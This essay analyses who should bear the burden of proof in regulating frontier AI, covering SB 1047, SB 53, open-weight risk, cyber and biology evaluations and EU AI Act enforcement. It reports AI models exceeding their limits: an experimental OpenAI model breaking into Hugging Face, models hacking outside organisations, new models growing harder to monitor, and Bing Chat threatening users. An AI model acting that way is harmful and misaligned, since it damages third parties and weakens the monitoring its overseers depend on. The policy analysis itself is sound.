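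Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain, and warned that the state could still seek injunctions before any harm. It also suggested that prescriptive rules might make more sense in as little as two or three years, once companies had established better practices. Others thought the amendments to the bill had gone too far. In Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog*, the Transparency Coalition complained that the technology lobby had greatly weakened the bill.

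### The veto and SB 53

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, though he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. In his view, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them, while smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

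Newsom was right that computing power is a crude guide to danger, but SB 1047 used it only to decide which developers had duties. The safety duties concerned critical harms, so a developer didn't have to show that its model did ordinary tasks well, such as giving cooking advice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also objected that if a government lets companies build dangerous systems, it has no way to enforce limits on how people use them.

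In September 2025 Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, also by Wiener. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, it makes companies publish how they evaluate models for catastrophic risk and protects employees who raise concerns. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, figures that federal bills reused in 2026.

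Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for using disclosure in place of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". The law is close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, but it leaves out the added liability after a catastrophe. A company has to describe its tests, but neither the company nor the state has to prove whether a model exceeds a danger threshold. If a model solves 24 of 40 tasks, SB 53 may make the score public, but it doesn't specify what should happen next.

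### Why nobody can certify a general tool

The general-purpose argument starts from the fact that a model does nothing until someone uses it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, compared models to computers and pens. A model turns one set of numbers into another, and whether the result is harmful depends on who uses it and what they connect it to. Howard concluded that regulators can try to make particular uses safe but cannot make the model itself safe.

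The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their clearest example is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and only the linked page may be harmful. A model asked to write the message has no access to that page, so no amount of training would let it reliably distinguish a criminal's request from an office worker's.

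A developer asked to prove its model safe would therefore have to rule out harm from every user, in every setting, with every tool, and allow for later changes to the model. The Assembly committee doubted that this was possible even for SB 1047's narrower list of harms. Under the June bill, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with almost a third as much computing power as its original training. But OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of text). GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures.

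Howard thought that a developer could guarantee safety only by offering people a restricted service instead of the full model. The few companies with full access would then gain enormous power over everyone else. He preferred to hold people liable for harmful uses and to protect places where misuse could do the most damage, such as chemical laboratories.

*Design Mandate Proposals Threaten American AI Leadership* (Lyons, 2025) drew on the Supreme Court's 1984 Betamax decision. Film and television studios had tried to stop Sony from selling video recorders because many customers used them to infringe copyright. The Court refused because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing use", which left the studios to sue the people who misused it. Lyons argued that American law has usually intervened against dual-use technology only after actual harm. He was criticizing Colorado's law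 on biased AI decisions, but the same reasoning would apply to SB 1047.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued against licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026). He doubted that one licensing body could understand all the risks of so broad a technology, and he expected both the AI industry and its opponents to pressure that body. He wrote that a licensing regime would be "too deep a concentration of power".

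### Testing for one danger at a time

These arguments are convincing against a duty to prove that a model is safe in general, but much weaker against a duty to measure one named capability. Testers can give a model a set of software systems and count how many it breaks into, without knowing who will use the model later or why. SB 1047 mostly named its harms this specifically, but its catch-all for "other" harms of comparable severity would have required a developer to search for dangers that nobody had specified.

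Narayanan and Kapoor's example also fits phishing better than some other dangers. An email can be harmless or harmful depending on the link, but a working method of breaking into a power plant's software is risky for many more people to have. Even so, a model's high score on a test doesn't show how much harm its release would cause. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, and an attack fails if they have already repaired the flaw it needs. A legislature that sets a threshold has to make some judgment about the model's users and surroundings before anyone runs the test.

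Howard's comparison with a pen leaves out a difference that Anthropic pointed out in its July letter. A laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its laptops to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse some kinds of help. Anthropic concluded that developers should investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it, although it opposed most enforcement before harm occurs.

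The Betamax rule would give developers almost complete protection, since every general-purpose model has substantial harmless uses. The rule made more sense for video recorders, because each illegal copy did limited damage and the studios could sue over it afterwards. The Court was also interpreting existing copyright law and left Congress free to write a different rule for the technology. The decision supports caution about banning dual-use products, but it doesn't address a use that could kill thousands of people.

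General-purpose models are harder to test because they may have several dangerous capabilities. Suppose the law names five, each with its own 40-task test, and a model's true success rate on each is 30%, well below the 50% threshold. To pass a test under a developer-burden rule, the model must succeed on no more than 14 tasks, which happens about 81% of the time. If the five results are independent, it passes all five only about 34% of the time. With 160 tasks per test, it would pass all five more than 99% of the time.

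A state-burden rule has a related problem, because false alarms become more likely as tests are added. A model exactly at the threshold has about a 4% chance of reaching the 26 successes the regulator needs on one test, but about a 19% chance of doing so on at least one of five. Requiring higher scores would reduce these false alarms but miss more hazards, so a longer list of hazards requires larger tests under either rule. Larger tests cost more money, but that is a much smaller problem than having to prove a model safe for every possible use.

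Critics are also right that a false alarm does a lot of harm when a model has many uses. If a regulator blocks a model over its hacking abilities, programmers, translators and medical researchers lose it too. But having many uses also makes a missed hazard more harmful, because a useful model spreads quickly and one release may carry several dangers.

If missing a hazard would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, restricting the model is worthwhile when the probability that it is above the threshold is more than 10%. If the model's generality doubles both harms, the figure is still 10%. Generality favours the state-burden rule only if it increases the harm from false alarms by a larger proportion than the harm from missed hazards, and the rule's supporters would need to show that it does.

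### Restricting part of a model

Regulators can reduce the harm from false alarms by restricting only a model's dangerous functions. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. According to Ball, it shared the model with companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft so that they could fix flaws in important software. In September, by contrast, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it would make its new flagship model widely available, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

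The OpenAI release is good evidence against the claim that regulating one capability means banning a whole general-purpose model. A regulator unsure about a model with 24 successes on a hacking test could ask for limits on hacking without restricting translation. The developer-burden rule already allows this because it accepts adequate safeguards. Someone would still have to show that the safeguards work, and users might find ways around them. Measurements of both the capability and the safeguards would be uncertain.

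Howard would object that partial restrictions create the inequality he feared, because the developer and a few chosen partners keep the full capability. This is a real drawback, but a smaller one than the public losing access to the whole model. The approach also depends on the developer keeping control of the model, since someone with their own copy may be able to remove the restrictions.

Ball's alternative is compatible with testing for particular dangers. He opposed leaving AI unregulated and wanted more transparency about cyberattacks, biological weapons and other severe risks. He also wanted federal agencies to test frontier models for national security risks, and private organisations to check companies' safety claims. A single body that licensed models for every purpose would face the problem he described, but an agency that tested only for hacking, or only for help with biological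 weapons, would have a much smaller job.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed applying the law to large AI developers instead of to particular models or uses. The law might cover, for example, any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a certain amount. The paper estimated that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, partly because these companies' risky products change quickly.

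Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had good reasons to move away from regulating models. Developers increasingly combine several models with other software, so the capability that matters may belong to the whole system. That capability can also change with the computing power used to run the system, while SB 1047's main measure was the computing power used for training. Some dangers also arise inside a company before it releases anything, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

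Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach removes most of the doubt about who is covered, because accountants can work out a company's research spending far more reliably than testers can find a model's true success rate. If the law then requires only disclosure and safe procedures, nobody has to prove that a model is above or below a danger threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the main task, at least for now, was to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

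But the proposal to target companies left open what a covered company would have to do. If the law lets a regulator stop a release because the model is too dangerous, it must still specify whether the regulator or the company prevails when the evidence is inconclusive, such as when the model solves 24 of 40 tasks.

A law could require every covered company to run 160 tasks on each new system. The regulator would then have better evidence of whether the system is dangerous, even if it also had the burden of persuasion. This would avoid a problem in the 1976 chemicals law, under which the regulator needed evidence of possible risk before it could require testing.

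Regulating companies also has drawbacks. A small firm with a dangerous specialised model might spend too little to come under the law. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047. And if the penalties included suspending a company's right to develop AI, a single false alarm could hold back all its models, including those that nobody thought dangerous.

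## Open-weight models and speculative harm

A developer can no longer enforce restrictions on its model once it publishes the weights, the trained parameters that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can make every user delete it. If regulators must prove that an open-weight model is dangerous before they restrict it, they may get the proof too late for a restriction to do much good.

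### The NTIA report and marginal risk

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open-weight models. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict such models or that it never should. It compared restricting the weights, promoting openness and monitoring the risks, and recommended monitoring. The government would collect and evaluate evidence, then restrict access or take other measures if the risks grew. Until then, developers could keep releasing weights even though the risks were uncertain.

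NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger that open-weight models add to existing dangers. It counted a risk only if that risk was greater than the risk from closed models, from search engines and other technology, and from weights already in circulation. If a model gives someone information they could have found just as easily with a search engine, blocking the model wouldn't make anyone safer, so a regulator would have little reason to do it.

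A few months earlier, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had turned this idea into a six-step procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Researchers specify who might do what with the model, then examine the risk and the defences that would exist without it. They present evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds, assess how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was not yet good enough to establish the marginal risk. They thought people disagreed about the risks partly because earlier studies had covered different steps.

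A decision about a ban should depend on marginal risk, but marginal risk is harder to measure than capability. In the 40-task example, the regulator needs 26 successes, six more than a model at the threshold would average. If the regulator must instead show that a new model outperforms an existing tool, and tests each on a separate set of 40 tasks, chance affects both scores. When both have a true success rate of 50%, the regulator needs a lead of eight tasks to meet the 5% level. Giving both the same tasks would usually reduce the lead needed.

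The baseline also moves with each release, so each new model might add only a little to the danger from the last one even as the total danger grows a great deal. NTIA partly anticipated this problem and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems didn't make it wise to release another.

NTIA also admitted that its approach might produce evidence too late. Most research used models already released, so any grounds for restricting weights might appear only after the weights were public. The agency suggested watching closed models for early warnings, since open models would probably match them within months or years.

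### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a leading advocate of permissionless innovation. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he describes the precautionary principle as allowing a government to block a technology until its creators prove that it won't cause any theoretical harm. He objects that this treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent".

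Thierer argues that people discover most of a technology's faults by using it, so a law that prevents its use also prevents them from finding and correcting those faults. The public also loses benefits that nobody can count, because the products never exist. Precautionary rules can also fail to prevent harms that nobody predicted. He concludes that critics must prove a risk with a cost-benefit analysis, and that governments should generally rely on remedies that apply after a product is released, such as lawsuits, consumer protection law and product recalls.

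The comparison with criminal law is weaker than it sounds. Courts presume innocence because they consider punishing an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one. With AI models, people disagree about whether a false alarm is worse than a missed hazard.

Thierer's argument about learning is much stronger, at least for faults that a developer can correct. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, customers complain and the company fixes it. But the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Recalls, one of his own remedies, don't work on files that thousands of people have copied.

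Thierer would reserve the most extreme precautions for harms that are, for example, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he accepts limits on nuclear and chemical technology. He doesn't specify how many of these conditions a harm must meet. Releasing an open-weight model that could help someone cause a catastrophe would be irreversible, but the catastrophe might still be improbable. Much of his disagreement with supporters of precaution is therefore about how probable a catastrophe has to be before the state may act.

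### Evidence that nobody gathers

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from gathering it. They were replying to people who had called for policy based on evidence, including Governor Newsom, in his veto of SB 1047, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new kinds of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risks.

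Developers have much of the relevant evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and a good safety record may be weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it broke apart during its 1986 launch.

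Casper and colleagues also compared recent statements about AI with statements by opponents of tobacco regulation in the 1960s and of action on climate change in 1990. In each debate, opponents of regulation said the science was too uncertain to justify action. This comparison is the weakest part of their case because a company with a harmless product would also ask for proof, and tobacco is as unrepresentative an example as asbestos.

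Their point about who has the evidence is much harder to answer. The testing trap in American chemicals law is a good example of the problem. They concluded that the first AI laws should help people identify and study risks, and proposed 15 objectives for doing so.

A duty to collect evidence need not be a ban, though a supporter of permissionless innovation might call it precaution under another name. The law can require developers to produce evidence and still require the state to prove that a model is dangerous. NTIA's advice was compatible with this, since it opposed restrictions on weights but would have let the government compel audits and disclosures where appropriate.

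Testing costs money, which is a fair objection for small developers, and a test that must finish before release is in effect a short ban. The length of that ban matters a great deal. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 but withheld its weights because of the model's hacking ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. A legal duty to wait that long would be a burden, but developers could still learn by trial and error.

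### A trial in a biology laboratory

In 2024 NTIA found that no existing model gave people more help with biological weapons than they could get from the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial on a related question. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no instruction in the laboratory work.

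The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This made the test more relevant to open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

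The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly have been from 1.6% to about 17%.

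Suppose a law restricted any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of success. The interval includes 2, so this trial couldn't prove whether the models were above or below the threshold, and the outcome would depend on whether the regulator or the developers had the burden of proof. If the threshold were a tripling, the developers could prove compliance, at least for novices doing these tasks with these models.

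The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A statistically insignificant result from such a trial is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Other measures suggested that AI helped somewhat. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. A regulator could use that figure to argue that AI "more likely than not" helped, but not that it doubled anyone's chances of success.

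This trial gives the sceptics some support. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, the best models now score up to 60% higher than experts with PhDs on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. Someone who knew only such scores would probably have expected AI to help the novices much more than it did. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource.

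Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst case. The models dated from mid-2025, and 40% of the participants with AI access never uploaded an image for it to analyse, so AI might have helped more if it had been used better. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

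### Hacking and the open-weight lag

There is much stronger evidence that models can hack. In 2024 NTIA thought the marginal risk to computer security was unclear, and that the main near-term effect might be on phishing and similar tricks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest improvements in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Of the two best closed models, one has completed it in six of ten attempts and the other in seven of ten.

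In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI estimated how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated networks, it matched a top closed model from almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If a lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an open-weight model would match them between August and November 2026. But UK AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those two models' jumps in capability.

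The simulated networks have no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to the network, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. Still, it is no longer reasonable to call the capability itself speculative. It remains uncertain how much harm published weights would add, because closed models can also cause damage and open ones can help defenders. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model after hosted models blocked the work.

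### Testing without the developer's permission

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can test the model without asking the developer. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and in April 2026 it judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models.

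When a model's weights are open, a regulator can run its own tests, with as many tasks and as much effort on elicitation as it likes. This removes what seemed the weakest point in the case for the state-burden rule, that a developer who runs the tests can keep them small. The computing cost can be modest. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 160 attempts would cost around $7,400, plus staff time.

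A government that wants American companies to win has a reason to emphasise their competitors' faults when it tests AI models. The US government's 2025 report on DeepSeek called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). But outsiders can run their own tests on models with published weights, which should reassure people who support the state-burden rule on grounds of due process.

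The disadvantage of making regulators prove danger is that the proof may come after a model's weights are public. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment about three weeks later, on 8 July. It found that the model could hack about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and that users running their own copies could get around its safeguards. If CAISI had needed to prove that the model exceeded a danger threshold, it might have had good evidence but no way to retrieve the copies.

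The British and American institutes ran the next major test, of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, before the model's weights were published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their first results on 23 July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on 41 tasks about exploiting software flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

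Kimi K3 also completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from less than 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. A regulator with only these ten attempts to go on would have had four days to decide how much the result mattered.

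A government can still act against companies that host or use a model after its publication. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which makes legal orders more effective. In July 2026 the White House reportedly favoured bans on particular Chinese models over a blanket ban (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*). Such bans would mainly affect companies that obey the law, since a criminal with a copy of a banned model could keep using it. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others warned against "premature restrictions" in an open letter (The News International, *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*). Many of the signatories profit from open models, but they were right that a ban would also take useful tools from researchers and small companies.

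A short period of testing before publication seems a better compromise. A law could require developers to give government testers the weights three weeks in advance, about as long as CAISI spent on GLM-5.2. If the state hadn't proved by then that the model was above the threshold, the developer could publish. The state would keep the burden of persuasion but have a chance to meet it while a restriction could still work.

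This would be prior restraint in Thierer's sense, and perhaps in the constitutional sense too. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considered it unclear whether weights are speech but thought any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

An American law might also have little power over developers in China, who have published many of the leading open-weight models. China may limit those releases itself. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on some advanced AI technology, as Shivam (2026) reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The proposed thresholds include 10^26 computing operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards, and none of them would require proof that a model was dangerous.

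## The EU AI Act and regulators' capacity

The European Union's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, but a model that crosses it stays on the market. Its developer takes on extra duties and can avoid them only by showing that the model doesn't pose the risk they address. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, then wants to force changes to the model, it has to make the case that the model is dangerous. The Act therefore comes close to putting the burden of proof on the developer for obligations that cost relatively little and on the regulator for more drastic ones.

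### From notification to recall

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 computing operations, and the model solves 24 of 40 hacking tasks in the developer's own tests. Suppose also that the Commission considers a true success rate above 50% too dangerous, though the Act contains no such figure.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". This classifies it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which roughly means that it is capable enough that it could do large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. *Article 52* lets the developer argue that its model is an exception, but the classification stands unless the developer can demonstrate this, so unresolved doubt about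 the danger counts against the developer.

For a model below 10^25 operations, the Commission has to act first. It can designate the model only after deciding that its capabilities or impact match those of the larger models that are covered by presumption. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons.

Classification doesn't block a release, and none of these articles makes the developer wait for official approval. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the developer must test the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. It can show that it complies by following an official code of practice or by convincing the Commission that its own approach is adequate. A developer that ran 40 tasks might have trouble convincing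 the Commission if its competitors all ran 160.

The Commission can ask for the results without any evidence of danger. Article 91 lets it request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, as long as it explains the purpose and legal basis. This avoids the testing trap in the American chemicals law of 1976. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission. Under Article 90, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk, and 24 successes out of 40 would probably be enough.

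The Commission's AI Office could then test the model itself. *Article 92* allows this when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the developer may have to provide, including the model's weights, its source code and every kind of access that the company's employees have. The developer must also remove technical limits that would seriously impede the test. Suppose the AI Office ran 160 tasks and the model again solved 60% of them. A model exactly at the 50% threshold would solve at least 96 by luck less than 1% of the time.

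The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't see what the testers are doing. This stops a developer from learning the test tasks and training its next model on them, but it also makes a bad result harder to challenge. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the developer eventually gets the documents mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see most of the rest of the file, though the Commission's internal documents stay closed.

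Under Article 93, the Commission can demand steps to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The phrase doesn't specify a success rate or a level of confidence, so it isn't a decision rule. A concern seems to require less than proof that the danger exists. The Commission might be able to meet this standard with 24 successes out of 40, and it would be in a much stronger position with 96 out of 160.

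The article sets no comparable test for the harshest measures. The Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", the same condition that applies to every measure. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a milder measure, but the wording is open to dispute. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined.

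### Rights, fines and an easier case

Companies have considerable procedural protection under the AI Act. *Article 94* of the Act, as published on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, gives model developers the rights that *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gives sellers of other products. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an emergency it can act at once, but must then let the company respond as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

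Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before doing so, the Commission must hear the developer and find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The implementing regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to answer in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

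A developer would have these rights to notice, reasons, a hearing and an appeal whether the burden of proof fell on it or on the regulator. They answer much of the due-process argument because they protect the developer from arbitrary treatment in either case.

The Commission may not need to prove danger if it can show that the developer neglected its duties. Suppose the developer of the model with 24 successes stopped at 40 tasks because it didn't want a clearer answer. The Commission could argue that stopping there fell short of the state of the art, which is an infringement whether the model's true success rate is 40% or 60%. California's Attorney General would have had a similar advantage under the first version of SB 1047.

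The implementing regulation extends this to emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market on a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that a breach appears likely on first examination. A company that had tested thoroughly and disclosed everything would therefore be much better protected against the quickest way to stop a release.

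### The first requests

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU.

According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent two sets of requests on 29 August. The first asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, and it concerned copyright and transparency rather than danger. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that some of these companies were Chinese and that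 the Commission was drawing on advice from its 60-member scientific panel.

The AI Office titled the document a "Simple request for information", which left some doubt about whether the developer had to answer it. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but notes that under the part of the Act on AI systems, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. A developer "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and can be fined if it doesn't.

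In October the Commission disclosed that it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had hacked outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had already briefed officials in July, as The Financial Express reported. The AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

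Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents. One possible reason is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If courts read that exclusion broadly, the Commission could have trouble investigating accidents during internal testing. But Article 55 mentions risks that arise from a model's development, so the Commission could argue that the Act covers such accidents. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), developers also generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before the duties began in August 2025.

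*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed afterwards, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three campaign groups and several researchers and politicians urged the EU to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They complained that the Act's most demanding duties depended on developers' own declarations, which the EU needed more capacity to verify.

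Nothing in these reports suggests that the Commission had yet tried to establish a "serious and substantiated concern" about a particular model. It had started with the powers that require the least proof, which is sensible, but it means nobody knows how much evidence the higher standard requires.

### Too few people to judge

Critics of AI licensing often argue that regulators lack the staff, computing power or expertise to decide which models are safe. An agency without these might approve whatever a company submits, which gives the public false confidence. It might also delay harmless models because its staff can't tell them from dangerous ones. Developers can hire the people who best understand the technology, and an agency that relies on those experts for advice may write rules that suit the largest companies. Critics therefore want the agency to step in only when it has a definite case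 against a model.

The EU gives this argument some support. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, called the AI Office "significantly underresourced" for its task. He wrote that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and that the supply of qualified outside evaluators is even smaller. A recent amendment has also given the office more to supervise, including AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. Pour Demain, a campaign group that also signed the November letter, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The group wants stronger enforcement, so its estimate may be high. The EU was expanding the office in late July, according to Fortune (2026).

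But an agency that lacks the time or expertise to tell whether a model is safe can't prove that it is dangerous either. If the state bears the burden of proof, every model that the agency is unable to examine stays lawful.

Suppose developers release 30 models in a year, three of them above the danger threshold, and an agency can examine only ten. If it picks them at random and makes no mistakes, it will on average examine one of the dangerous models and leave two unexamined. If the agency must prove danger, those two stay on the market. A licensing rule would keep them off the market, but it would also hold up 18 harmless models. Licensing does less harm only if leaving a dangerous model on the market is more than nine times as bad as holding up a harmless one.

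A shortage of staff makes both rules worse, and it can't by itself show which is better. That depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. People who think dangerous models are very rare can reasonably prefer the state-burden rule for that reason, but not because the agency is weak.

If developers must test every model and hand over the results, an agency can concentrate on the ten with the most worrying scores instead of choosing at random. It might then examine all three dangerous models without hiring anyone. Checking a developer's work also usually takes less effort than designing and running new tests. This is the best answer to the capacity argument, and it is roughly what the EU has done, but it depends on developers testing well and reporting honestly. A developer that made little effort to bring out a model's hacking ability would report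 a low score, and the agency would examine other models instead. The agency still needs enough skilled staff to repeat some of the tests, including a few on models that appear safe.

The speed of enforcement also matters. Christoph compared the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. If an investigation of an AI model took that long, the developer might replace the model before the investigation ended.

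### What a state laboratory can measure

The UK AI Security Institute has shown how much a well-funded public body can find out. It tests models on a 32-step network attack in a cyber range, a practice network they can attack safely. In 2026 the institute first recorded three complete attacks in ten attempts, and later six in ten.

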